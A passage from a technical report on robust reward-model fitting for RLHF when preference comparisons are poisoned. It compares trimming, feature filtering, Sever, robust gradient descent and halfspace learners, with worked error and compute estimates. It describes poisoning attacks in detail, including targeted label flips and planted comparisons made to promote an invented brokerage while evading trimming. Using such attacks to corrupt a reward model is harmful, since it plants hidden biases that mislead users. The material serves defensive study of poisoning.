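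Trimming can still reduce the error from particular attacks. The earlier attack flips the 1,000 labels that most support θ and shortens θ̂ to a length of about 0.82. The flipped comparisons have margins below −2.5, as do only about 60 honest ones, so trimming 1% removes about 950 of the flips and brings the length back to about 0.99. The shortening is harmless here because the ranking depends only on the direction of θ̂.

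The attack along v is much harder to trim. Those 1,000 comparisons are extreme along v but ordinary along θ, so their flipped labels look like normal disagreement between annotators. The fitted reward has also moved towards v, which makes the flipped labels slightly more plausible. Trimming 1% removes about 40 flipped comparisons and 960 uncorrupted ones.

The honest comparisons that trimming removes are those where the annotator made a choice the model gave less than about a 15% chance. Such choices are expected under the Bradley-Terry model, and the fitted model's confidence depends on how often they occur. Removing them makes annotators seem to agree more than they do. In the running example, trimming 1% of entirely clean data increases the length of the fitted θ from 1 to about 1.14, an error about as large as the bias of 0.13 from the attack along v.

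Guessing ε too high makes this worse. If a developer trims 10% of clean data to be safe, the fitted length rises to about 2.2. The ranking of responses stays the same in this idealised case, but reward differences are more than twice as large as they should be.

With real annotators, the ranking can change too. If most people prefer detailed answers and a few prefer short ones, trimming may remove the comparisons in which a short answer's win looks most surprising, because the algorithm cannot tell a minority preference from an attack.

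### When the kept comparisons are separable

A set of comparisons is separable if some θ gives every comparison a positive margin. Making that θ longer then always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood in ordinary logistic regression has no maximum. The trimmed algorithm returns a vector of length R, whatever R the developer chose. The flipped labels also have positive margins, so ranking by likelihood gives no information about which labels are wrong.

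Comparisons are more likely to be linearly separable when the features have many dimensions. By Cover's 1965 counting theorem, n comparisons in general position in d dimensions, with random labels, are separable with the same probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than d heads. For d = 4,096, this probability is 98% with 8,000 comparisons, 50% with 8,192 (2d) and about 1% with 8,400. Labels that follow a real preference are easier to separate than random ones, so separability remains a danger in somewhat larger data sets.

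Trimming makes separation possible at even larger sample sizes, because the algorithm may discard exactly the comparisons that prevent it. A counting argument shows that, with 1% trimming and random labels, separation becomes very unlikely above about 12,400 comparisons.

The running example, with 100,000 comparisons, is well clear of these limits. A developer would not be well clear of them when fitting a separate reward to 5,000 coding comparisons, or a linear head to the smallest sets in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which had 500 pairs for 2,048 features.

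Overfitting weakens trimming even before the data becomes separable, because each comparison pulls θ̂ towards values that make its own label more likely. In the running example, this raises a flipped comparison's margin by up to 0.2. With 20,000 comparisons, the same estimate gives an increase of about 1, which is enough to hide many of the flips that trimming would otherwise catch.

### Can clean features be used to reduce the bias further?

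Under full corruption, a bias of order ε is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, show that clean features can remove this limit in linear regression. The features in their model are normally distributed. Each response is corrupted with probability ε, and its corrupted value may depend on x in any way. With noise of standard deviation σ₀, the best possible error is of order

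σ₀(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is 2.718…. The second term shrinks to zero as n grows, even if 10% of the responses are corrupted. This overturns a lower bound of order ε that another paper had claimed for the same model.

The improvement comes from the observations with the largest x. In one dimension, an error of δ in the slope changes the predicted response by δx, so a small error is easy to see when x is large. If the statistician uses only observations with |x| ≥ t, the bias falls from ε to about ε/t. A larger t leaves fewer observations, and because the normal distribution has thin tails, t can grow only like the square root of log n.

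In 4,096 dimensions nearly every x has length close to 64, so choosing the longest ones doesn't help. The optimal estimator selects observations separately along every direction, and searching over all directions is computationally infeasible. Median regression, which minimises the sum of |response − θ·x| and can be solved as a linear program, has an error of order σ₀(√(d/n) + ε). The paper gives evidence, based on statistical queries and low-degree polynomials, that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on ε by more than a constant factor.

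Even without this computational barrier, the result wouldn't help in the running example. The logarithm starts to grow only once ε exceeds √(d/n), which is 0.20 there. At ε = 1%, halving the bias would take about two billion observations, ignoring constants.

The model also assumes a weaker adversary, who can't choose which responses to corrupt. Diakonikolas and colleagues find that the bias of order ε is again unavoidable when the corrupted positions may depend on x. The theorems cover linear regression with normal noise, but the same distinction matters for preference labels. Suppose an adversary controls a random 1% of the comparisons in the running example and flips a label whenever that pushes the fit towards v. The fitted weight along v rises to only 0.02, compared with 0.13 when the adversary can pick from all 100,000 comparisons. A dishonest annotator who receives randomly assigned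 pairs is the weaker kind of adversary, while someone who can edit the finished data set is the stronger kind.

### Label-flip attacks on linear preference models

Two papers from 2026 study flipped labels in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. They focus on log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalising constant. For these policies, the DPO loss is again the logistic regression loss on x, with a scale factor β and an offset that comes from the initial policy.

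In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove that flipping a preference label changes the gradient by a fixed vector here, as it does for linear reward models. An attacker with a particular target must therefore find flips whose vectors add up to the required change. Deciding whether such flips exist is NP-hard in general.

They also prove that the number of flips must be at least the length of the required change in the summed gradient divided by the length of the largest change one flip can make. This bound is loose in high dimensions because it allows every flip to change the gradient in exactly the required direction. In the running example, the same reasoning gives about 320 flips to reduce the fitted weight along θ to zero, while the calculation above gives 10,300.

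Attacks that flipped few labels also fell well short of their targets in experiments. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) attacked samples of 6,000 training pairs from three preference data sets. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the target gradient uncancelled, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%.

Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set built from Reddit, with 384-dimensional features. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the longest feature differences, and in a pattern aimed at a chosen policy. The table shows how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt.

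| Method | Random flips | Flips on the longest differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Down-weight pairs with high loss | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Correct for a known flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Drop the longest differences | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Quadratic penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Drop the longest differences, with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

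Down-weighting high-loss pairs, a soft form of trimming, did worse than no defence in every column. With so many targeted flips, the fit partly follows the false labels, so correctly labelled pairs start to have high loss and are down-weighted. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which assumes an ε far smaller than the 30% corruption rate here, but it does show that trimming can be worse than no defence outside that range.

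The correction for a known flip rate worked very well on random flips and very badly on targeted ones because of how it changes the average m. Random flips at a rate of 30% multiply the expected value of m by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the correction in effect multiplies m by 2.5 to undo this. If the flips are targeted, the correction also multiplies the adversary's shift by 2.5.

Dropping the comparisons with the longest feature differences does not use the labels. It limits the effect of any remaining flip, and it removed every flip in the attack on the longest differences. But it depends on the differences varying in length. In the whitened running example, nearly all of them have length close to 64, so the method would be little better than deleting comparisons at random.

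Among the methods in the table, the quadratic penalty, which pulls the policy towards its starting point, protected best against targeted flips. It adds curvature in directions where the data provides little. Without it, the bounds that Yang and colleagues prove on the change in the weights divide by the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance. These bounds also require training to stay in a bounded region, because the curvature vanishes far out along a direction that separates the data. If the features have total variance 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0002, a gradient change of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 200 on the change in the weights, which is too large to be useful.

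The penalty also moves the fit away from the clean answer when there is little corruption. With 5% targeted flips in the smaller experiments, it increased the deviation from 0.015 to 0.030 on Stanford Human Preferences, from 0.015 to 0.039 on HH-RLHF and from 0.010 to 0.023 on UltraFeedback. (These figures compare only two responses per prompt, so they aren't on the same scale as the table.) Dropping the longest differences didn't help there either, with deviations of 0.018, 0.015 and 0.013 respectively.

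In a further test, the attack was fixed at 20% targeted flips, and the number of pairs to drop or down-weight was chosen by comparing the results with a policy trained on clean labels. Without the penalty, keeping every pair at full weight was best in 16 of 18 runs. A developer wouldn't have that clean policy, and would find it even harder to know when removing pairs does more good than harm.

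## Fitting the reward when the responses are corrupted too

An adversary who writes responses chooses the feature difference x as well as the label y. The limits on the damage from flipped labels no longer apply, because they require every x to come from honest people. As before, the figures for the running example assume normal, whitened features and a true θ of length 1, and ignore sampling error unless otherwise stated.

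### How planted responses get past trimming

Suppose an adversary wants the reward to favour praise for an invented brokerage. Let v be the direction in which praise shifts the features, at right angles to θ. The obvious attack, which has little effect, is to plant 1,000 comparisons whose feature difference has length 64 and points along v, with the praising response marked as preferred. Once θ̂ has a weight of 0.06 along v, the model gives each planted label a probability of 98%, so the planted comparisons hardly affect the gradient.

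The attack works much better if the praising response is also worse in every other respect. Each planted vector yx is then 45v − 45θ, which again has length 64. The model can make these labels likely only by giving v at least as much weight as θ, and ordinary logistic regression does that. The fitted weight along θ falls from 1 to 0.44, and the weight along v rises from 0 to 0.47. The adversary can turn the learned reward vector by any angle up to about 90 degrees by changing the mixture of v and −θ, although larger angles also make the reward vector shorter.

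Trimming doesn't help, because the alternating algorithm starts at θ̂ = 0 and its first refit is close to this ordinary fit. Under that refit, every planted label has a probability of 77%. The least likely 1% of comparisons are uncorrupted and have probabilities below about 22%, so the algorithm drops 1,000 uncorrupted comparisons and keeps all the planted ones.

The algorithm has stopped in the wrong place. Dropping the planted comparisons and fitting the rest would give an average log-likelihood of −0.60, which is higher than the value of about −0.64 where it stopped. When only the labels are corrupted, every stopping point is provably close to θ, but the proof assumes that the features x are uncorrupted. Awasthi and colleagues point out that a label's likelihood is a poor indicator of corruption once the adversary also controls the features.

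### Filtering the features before fitting

The planted comparisons fit the model well, but their feature differences are as unusual as those in the earlier cluster attack, so a filter that uses only x deletes all of them in one round.

In *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020), Pensia, Jog and Loh proposed filtering the data before fitting a linear regression. After filtering, they use a classical estimator that resists bad labels but not bad features, such as Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, or least trimmed squares, the linear-regression form of trimmed likelihood. In a simulation with heavy-tailed data and an adversary, deleting 30 of 200 points before fitting greatly improved both estimators.

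Awasthi and colleagues extend the method to logistic regression and other models:

1. Whiten the feature differences with the known covariance Σ.
2. Filter the whitened vectors without looking at the labels.
3. Run the alternating trimmed fit on the comparisons that remain.

For binary labels, the proved error rate is ε log(1/ε), the same as for flipped labels alone, and it requires the same order of comparisons, d/ε². For linear regression, the algorithm is the same as Pensia, Jog and Loh's version with least trimmed squares. Their original analysis of that version gave an error of order √ε.

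The key step in the proof is to limit how far a small group of comparisons can lie along any one direction. The filter enforces this limit by leaving a total variance close to 1 in every direction. The honest comparisons account for almost all of that variance, so the surviving planted ones can add only a small amount s. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, they change the average gradient along any direction by at most √(εs). With enough data, s is of order ε log(1/ε), so this bound is of order ε√log(1/ε).

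This last argument doesn't depend on trimming, so it also applies to ordinary logistic regression on the filtered comparisons. Again, trimming doesn't improve the guarantee for binary labels.

The running example has too few comparisons to make s that small. The corrected filter threshold of 1.52 allows an s of about 0.37, so the gradient can change by √(0.01 × 0.37) = 0.06. Dividing by the curvature of 0.21 gives a change of at most 0.29 in the fitted weight. Trying different mixtures of v and −θ suggests that the adversary can shift the weight by about 0.2 along v, with or without trimming. That is much smaller than 0.47 and somewhat larger than the 0.13 that 1,000 flipped labels can achieve.

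All of this assumes that the developer knows Σ. Without it, the filter doesn't know how much variance to expect in each direction.

### Mandal and colleagues' version for reward learning

Mandal and colleagues adapt the method to human preferences and add a step that estimates Σ from the corrupted data. The July 2026 revision of their paper gives this procedure as Algorithm 1:

1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
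2. Use the first part to compute a robust estimate Σ̂ of the covariance of the feature differences.
3. Whiten the feature differences in the second part with Σ̂, and filter them.
4. Run the alternating trimmed fit on the comparisons that remain, allowing θ̂ a length of at most √d and stopping when the log-likelihood rises by less than ε².
5. Use the third part and the fitted reward to learn a policy.

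The split makes Σ̂ independent of the data it whitens, and each part still has about 1% corruption. But the fit in the running example uses only 33,333 comparisons, which raises its sampling error from 0.45 to about 0.8. A developer who only wants the reward could split the data into two halves instead.

The paper covers sequences of several actions. For a single response, the theorem bounds the raw error of θ̂ by a constant times

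(ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))).

In this formula, L is the greatest length of a response's feature vector, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ must be at least ξL. The theorem requires n of order d/ε², the same 41 million as before.

The appendix shows that this sample size is enough for the trimmed fit but not for the two steps that prepare its data. For step 2, Mandal and colleagues use a covariance estimator from the 2024 paper on sub-Gaussian distributions discussed earlier. The estimator needs a number of samples polynomial in d^t, and they set t = log(1/ε) for the accuracy they want. At ε = 1%, t is 4.6, but the estimator accepts only powers of two. Even t = 4 gives d⁴, again about 280 trillion. A later proposition in the paper replaces d with an unspecified polynomial in d, but the problem remains because the exponent log(1/ε) grows without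 limit as ε shrinks.

For step 3, the proof that the whitened data is stable uses n of order d³/ε², or about 690 trillion. The proof may be loose, since Awasthi and colleagues need no more than d/ε² for a similar property when the covariance is known. The requirements of step 2 are harder to avoid, because no known method estimates a general sub-Gaussian covariance this accurately from so few samples in a practical amount of time.

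The assumptions are also very restrictive in high dimensions. A feature difference has length at most 2L, so its total variance is at most 4L². Spread over d directions, this leaves at most 4L²/d for the direction with the least variance. The theorem requires that variance to be at least ξL, with ξ at least 5ε, and together these conditions give

ε ≤ 0.8L/d.

If L = 1 and d = 4,096, the theorem tolerates at most 19 corrupted comparisons out of 100,000. Tolerating 1% corruption would require an L of at least 51, which would make the factor e^(2L) in the error bound exceed 10⁴⁴.

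That factor appears because the logistic curve is flat far from zero, where the likelihood provides little information about θ. The proof assumes that |θ·x| never exceeds L. With L = 1, this means that annotators prefer the higher-reward response in any pair at most 73% of the time. The algorithm lets θ̂ have a norm of up to √d, or 64, which would allow much larger reward differences than the proof does.

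The order of the steps still makes sense. A developer can replace step 2 with a covariance measured on trusted pairs, which also makes the three-way split unnecessary. The result is Awasthi and colleagues' procedure with an estimated Σ in place of the exact one.

### Taking a robust average of the gradients

A second approach leaves the features alone and protects the gradient. Two groups found it independently at about the same time. Prasad and colleagues describe it in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, give a similar algorithm. Applied to a reward model, it works as follows:

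1. Start with θ̂ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ(θ̂) of every comparison.
3. Estimate the mean of these gradients with a filter instead of a plain average.
4. Move θ̂ a fixed multiple of this estimate, and shorten it if it is longer than some limit R.
5. Repeat from step 2 until θ̂ stops changing.

In the brokerage attack, the planted gradients have length 32 at θ̂ = 0, while honest gradients have a standard deviation of one half in every direction, so the filter finds the planted comparisons before θ̂ has moved.

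The developer needs only an upper limit on the variance of honest gradients, not their full covariance. The logistic weight is below 1, so this variance never exceeds the variance of x. Knowing only a limit makes the bias larger, and each average gradient can be wrong by order √ε times the largest standard deviation. The method requires about d/ε comparisons.

Awasthi and colleagues compare the assumptions behind two such results. Prasad and colleagues assume that the features have bounded eighth moments. Jambulapati, Li, Schramm and Tian (2021) assume only a condition relating the fourth moments to the variance, and their algorithm runs in nearly linear time. Both results give an error of order √ε and require the model's curvature to stay between two positive constants. Logistic regression satisfies this requirement only if reward differences are bounded, because σ′(z) approaches zero as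 z grows.

Without whitening, the gradient error can cause a whitened error of order √(εκ) in θ̂, as argued earlier. At κ = 450 and ε = 1%, √(εκ) is about 2.1, more than twice the length of the true θ.

A large κ slows convergence too. With whitened features and the usual step size, each step near θ removes about 80% of the error at right angles to θ. But when κ = 450, a step removes only about 0.2% of the error in the direction with the least variance. Reducing that error tenfold would take about 1,250 steps, and each step runs the filter again.

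Whitening with a covariance from trusted pairs removes both problems, but a developer who has that covariance can also filter the features. In the whitened running example, √ε times one half is 0.05, which corresponds to an error of about 0.24 in the fitted weight along v, ignoring constants. Filtering the features leaves an error of about 0.2. The errors are close because 100,000 comparisons are too few for the sharper guarantee to make much difference.

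### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues noticed that when they kept the filter's deletions from one gradient step to the next, most later runs of the filter removed nothing. Running the filter is also more expensive than taking a gradient step. Their main algorithm, Sever, therefore fits the model completely before each round of filtering:

1. Fit the model to the current data with any standard method.
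2. Compute every comparison's gradient at the fitted θ̂, and subtract the average.
3. Score each comparison as the ordinary filter does, by its gradient's squared projection on the direction of greatest variance.
4. If the total score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise delete the comparisons above a random cutoff and return to step 1.

In the brokerage attack, ordinary logistic regression first produces the distorted reward described above. At that fit, the gradients of the planted comparisons have length 15, so their scores are about 220, while honest comparisons score at most about 10. A cutoff between these values removes all the planted comparisons, and the next fit recovers θ. Ranking comparisons by their loss would fail here, because the planted labels have above-average likelihood under the distorted reward.

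If the gradients on clean data have variance at most V in every direction and for every θ, then with probability at least 90% Sever returns a θ̂ at which their average has length of order √(εV). The proof needs roughly d/ε samples. This guarantee is weaker than recovery of θ, because how close θ̂ is to θ also depends on the curvature, as in robust gradient descent.

The best-known test of Sever is on spam detection. Diakonikolas and his co-authors used emails from the Enron corpus, with 4,137 training examples in 5,116 dimensions. They trained a support vector machine, which is linear like logistic regression but ignores examples it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. They used a published poisoning attack to plant emails under 96 settings, and compared Sever with defences that delete examples by length, loss or gradient size, or that fit random subsets.

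On clean data the test error was 3%. With 1% corruption, the worst attack on Sever raised it to 7.4%, while the worst attacks on the other methods raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%. These results are encouraging for reward models because the test used a similar number of features and far fewer examples than the proof requires. However, every method was given the true corruption rate, the strength of the classifier's penalty was chosen using clean data, and the attacker added examples without deleting any.

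At 3% corruption, the worst error for Sever was 13.5%. In six of the 48 attacks examined, some planted emails were classified correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and Sever couldn't detect them. After two rounds had deleted other planted emails, the fit changed, and the undetected ones then caused errors. A third round reduced the error in all six attacks to at most 7.4%.

A gradient filter on a reward model can miss planted comparisons in a similar way. In the simple attack, where the planted vectors point along v alone, each planted gradient has length about 1.3 and does not stand out from the honest ones. The weight along v is only 0.06, but Sever leaves these comparisons in the data, whereas a filter on the features would have removed them. A developer who uses Sever should run it until the scores fall below the threshold, rather than for a fixed number of rounds.

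The comparison most relevant to trimming used synthetic data in 500 dimensions. Deleting the examples with the highest loss left an error above 30% with 1.5% corruption, compared with 5.8% on clean data. Sever's error stayed at or below 9.05% with up to 3% corruption, even under the attacks chosen to damage it most.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues note that Sever works best when honest gradients have small variance in every direction, whereas real data often has large variance in a few directions and little in the rest. Language-model hidden states have this kind of spectrum. Without whitening, Sever's scores mostly measure variation along the high-variance directions, and an adversary can place corruptions along the others.

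### Predicting preferences instead of recovering θ

A developer may only need to predict which response people will prefer. This is easier than learning θ, because errors along directions with almost no variance barely matter and the length of θ̂ doesn't affect the ranking. For normal features, the probability that θ and θ̂ rank a pair differently is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The brokerage attack turns the ordinary fit by 47 degrees, so it reverses 26% of rankings. After filtering, the remaining bias of 0.2 turns the fit by about 13 degrees and reverses 7% of rankings.

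One way to measure prediction is the expected log-loss, the average of −log σ(yθ̂·x) on clean comparisons. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that robust gradient estimates are enough to keep the excess loss small, though not necessarily as small as possible. Because the loss is convex, the excess loss of θ̂ is at most the length of the true gradient at θ̂ times the distance from θ̂ to θ, so a small gradient guarantees a small excess loss even where the curvature is low.

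These guarantees are very weak for the running example. The loss per comparison is 0.693 if every response gets the same reward and 0.599 with the true θ, so the entire benefit of a reward model is 0.094. For convex losses, Sever's excess-loss bound is r√(εV) for a search region of radius r, which is 0.05 with r = 1 and V = ¼. A more general theorem for logistic loss gives ε^(1/4), or 0.32. Both figures leave out constants. If the curvature is at least 0.14, as it is near θ in whitened coordinates, the first bound improves to about 0.02.

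*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to cases where the distribution shifts between training and use. For convex losses such as the logistic, the method minimises the worst loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the clean one. It alternates between updating θ̂ with a robust average and updating a weight for each data point from the raw data. With about d/ε samples, the error in the worst-case loss is of order √ε times the length of θ. In the running example that is 0.10, again about as large as the reward model's whole benefit.

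A stricter version of the problem drops the probabilities and requires only the sign of θ·x. The points where this sign is positive form a halfspace, and computer scientists have long studied how to learn halfspaces from contaminated data, usually assuming full corruption.

*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) achieves the best possible error in this model. Earlier efficient algorithms could guarantee an error of 2ε + α, where α is a chosen tolerance. The factor of 2 arises because a classifier that makes εn mistakes on the observed sample may make all of them on clean points, and it may also misclassify the εn clean points that the adversary removed. No deterministic classifier can always do better. The new algorithm achieves ε + α by choosing its answers partly at random.

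Klivans and colleagues build on work by Blanc from the same year. For each candidate halfspace, one can estimate how much of the data an adversary must have replaced if that candidate were the true one. The goal is a randomized classifier that disagrees with each candidate by at most that candidate's estimate plus α. The true halfspace is one of the candidates and requires at most ε corruption, so the classifier's error is at most ε + α. They find such a classifier by repeatedly reweighting the candidates and making each prediction by weighted vote.

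For a single halfspace with normally distributed features, the running time is d raised to a power of about 1/α². With d = 4,096 and α = 0.1, that is about 10³⁶¹ operations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm also needs a sample of clean, unlabelled feature differences. Trusted pairs could supply these, but the developer could also use those pairs to whiten and filter.

In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) give a polynomial-time algorithm with a much weaker error guarantee. They assume that the features are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their error is of order ε^(1/25) when only labels are corrupted, and it is also a power of ε under full corruption. At ε = 1%, ε^(1/25) is 0.83, which is worse than guessing, though they note that the exponent could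 probably be improved. Polynomial-time algorithms for contaminated halfspaces already existed for normal and other log-concave features, but they depend on properties that ±1 features lack.

Honest disagreement also makes these results hard to apply to preferences. The contamination model assumes that every clean label matches the sign of θ·x. In the running example, honest annotators choose the worse response 33% of the time, and for a halfspace learner all those labels count as corrupted. Its ε becomes 34%, so even the optimal guarantee is only that it will identify the better response about 66% of the time, slightly less often than a single honest annotator, who does so 67% of the time.

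Chandrasekaran and colleagues have one theorem that fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, though it assumes clean data. Their algorithm uses about d/α² comparisons to find a θ̂ whose predicted preferences have a mean squared error of at most α, on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither the sample size nor the error depends on the length of θ, and the running time depends on that length only through its logarithm. Recovering θ itself gets much harder as its length grows. Extending this theorem to corrupted comparisons would be more useful for reward models than the halfspace results.

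Good average predictions also give little protection against an adversary with a narrow aim. If only one honest comparison in 10,000 mentions a brokerage, a reward that gets all such comparisons wrong loses just 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends first on who can influence x. If the developer writes the prompts and generates both responses, outside annotators control only the labels. If annotators or users submit responses, the developer should assume full corruption. Prompts written by outsiders can also be dangerous, because an adversary can choose prompts that make the developer's own model produce pairs with unusual feature differences.

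The choice of method also depends on how much the developer knows about the covariance of honest feature differences. Trusted pairs are the best source for estimating it, although the proofs assume the exact covariance is known. With a good estimate, the simplest option is a filter followed by ordinary logistic regression, and Sever can serve as a second check on the gradients. Robust gradient descent has similar guarantees to Sever but runs the filter far more often.

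The error column gives the order of the bias at ε = 1%, without constants. Every proof needs more comparisons than the running example has.

| Adversary controls | Covariance of honest x | Procedure | Error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Any, since the sample covariance is safe | Ordinary logistic regression, with a quadratic penalty if some directions have little variance | ε√log(1/ε), 0.02 | d/ε², 41 million |
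| Labels and responses | Known, or estimated from trusted pairs | Whiten, filter the features, then fit; trimming is optional | ε log(1/ε) with trimming, 0.05 | d/ε², 41 million |
| Labels and responses | Unknown, but similar in every direction | Sever, or robust gradient descent | √ε, 0.10 | d/ε, 410,000 |
| Labels and responses | Unknown and very uneven | Collect trusted pairs, keep their leading components, then whiten and filter | No useful guarantee without trusted pairs | — |

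## Running time and memory at embedding scale

Filtering 4,096-dimensional features takes little compute. In the running example, one round takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer, while computing the features takes about an hour on a GPU. Running time and memory become serious obstacles only for methods that need d² numbers per comparison, or for filters that work on the gradients of a whole language model. The counts below are calculated for the running example and treat each addition or multiplication as one operation.

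### One round of the filter

The 100,000 feature differences have 4,096 numbers each. At four bytes per number they take up 1.6 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory.

The direct way to run a round is to form the covariance matrix. Multiplying every pair of coordinates in each comparison and summing the results over all comparisons takes 2nd² operations, or 3.4 trillion. The matrix has d² entries and occupies 67 MB. Extracting its top eigenvector by standard methods takes a multiple of d³ operations. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) estimates about 150 seconds on one desktop core at d = 10,000. Scaling that by d³ gives about 10 seconds at d = 4,096.

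Power iteration finds the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix without forming the matrix. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by the covariance, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the part of v along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually turns towards the top eigenvector. To multiply v by the covariance, the computer projects each centred data point on v, then adds up the data points weighted by their projections. Each of these two stages takes 2 × n × d operations, so one step takes 1.6 billion operations and fifty steps take 82 billion, a fortieth of the number needed to form the covariance matrix.

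The number of steps needed depends on how far the top eigenvalue exceeds the next. The 1,000 planted copies raise it to 41.5 while the next is about 1.45, so three steps bring v within a tenth of a degree of the right direction. In clean data, many eigenvalues crowd just below 1.45, and v may take a very long time to settle on one eigenvector. This does no harm, because any direction with nearly the greatest variance is good enough for scoring, and the filter mainly needs the eigenvalue, to decide whether to stop. After fifty steps on clean data, the estimated eigenvalue should be about 1.43.

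Power iteration saves less time than you would expect from the operation counts. Every step reads the full 1.6 GB and does little arithmetic on each number, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. On a machine that reads 50 GB per second and performs a trillion operations per second, fifty steps take about 1.6 seconds and forming the covariance matrix takes 3.4 seconds.

### The number of rounds

*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) points out that the number of rounds is the only remaining bottleneck, since each round already takes nearly linear time. In the running example, planted vectors of ordinary length can't force the worst case of about d rounds. Nine or ten of them must share a direction before that direction's eigenvalue passes the corrected threshold of 1.52, so 1,000 planted vectors can force only about 100 rounds. With power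 iteration, those rounds take under three minutes on the machine just described.

If a developer expects many rounds, the full covariance matrix is the better choice because it is easy to update. Subtracting a deleted point's contribution takes 2d² operations, so deleting 2,000 points over the whole run takes 67 billion. Each step of power iteration on the stored matrix takes only 34 million operations, and using the matrix takes less total computation if the run lasts more than about forty rounds.

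Theorists have looked for algorithms whose running time stays close to nd, roughly the time it takes to read the data, whatever the adversary does. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gave the first such algorithm for constant ε. Dong and colleagues give its running time as nd/ε⁶, which at ε = 1% is about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, far more than the plain filter needs even in its worst case. In 2019 they removed the 1/ε⁶ factor with a method called entropy scoring. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) fits their algorithm into a general framework and gives a version that takes time nd log(1/ε), up to other logarithmic factors.

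Entropy scores are defined using the exponential of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Dong and colleagues avoid computing this exponential by using random projection, which estimates a vector's length from a few random inner products. If the entries of g are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average value of (g·u)² is the squared length of u. Averaging (g·u)² over r independent draws of g estimates that squared length with a relative error of about √(2/r), regardless of the dimension of u.

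Up to a common factor, the entropy score of a point x is the squared length of M(x − x̄), where M is the exponential of half the scaled covariance. This length can be estimated by averaging (g·M(x − x̄))² over r random vectors g. Because M is symmetric, g·M(x − x̄) equals (Mg)·(x − x̄), so the computer can apply M to the r random vectors instead of to 100,000 data points. It computes each Mg with a short series in which each term requires one multiplication by the covariance, as in power iteration. With r = 100 the scores are off by about 14%, which is accurate enough to separate planted points from clean points in the earlier ten-cluster example, where they score about 23 and 1 respectively. Dong and colleagues ran a fast approximate version on data with 8,192 dimensions.

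### Filtering compared with embedding

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. The running example has 200,000 responses. If each has 500 tokens and the model has eight billion parameters, embedding them takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting the prompts. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 67 minutes.

The table compares this with the methods from earlier sections. The robust gradient descent row uses the 1,250 steps estimated for κ = 450, with one filter round of fifty power-iteration steps per gradient step. The trimmed likelihood row uses the proved limit of 10,000 rounds, with an assumed 100 gradient steps per round.

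| Computation | Operations | Share of embedding cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding all responses | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Forming the covariance matrix | 3.4 × 10¹² | 1/480,000 |
| Fifty steps of power iteration | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1/20,000,000 |
| Robust gradient descent | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1/15,000 |
| Trimmed maximum likelihood | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1/1,000 |

Even the slowest of these adds about 0.1% to the compute needed for the features. The trusted data used for whitening is the expensive part of the defence. Embedding 100,000 trusted pairs takes as much compute as embedding the purchased comparisons, and embedding a million takes ten times as much, about eleven GPU-hours. The developer also has to generate the responses in those pairs. Most organisations that train reward models can still afford this, but it costs far more than the filter.

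### Covariance estimation in d² dimensions

Robust covariance estimation is much more demanding when it treats each matrix xxᵀ as a data point. Storing all 100,000 matrices takes 6.7 TB, or about half that if only one triangle of each symmetric matrix is kept. The covariance matrix of these matrices, flattened into vectors, has d⁴ entries and would take about 1,100 TB.

A developer could avoid storing either, because the projection of xxᵀ on a d-by-d matrix V is xᵀVx, which the computer can calculate from the original x. One step of power iteration in the d²-dimensional space then takes about 6.7 trillion operations. Fifty steps take about 340 trillion, which is a few thousand times as many as an ordinary filter round but still a small fraction of the number needed for embedding. A developer who writes this version would be limited more by the number of comparisons the method requires than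 by computing power.

### Measured running times

Anderson and Phillips timed several methods on a 2022 MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory, using 500-dimensional data with a simple form of corruption. Each reported time is an average of five runs.

| Method | n = 500 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0002 s | 0.0002 s |
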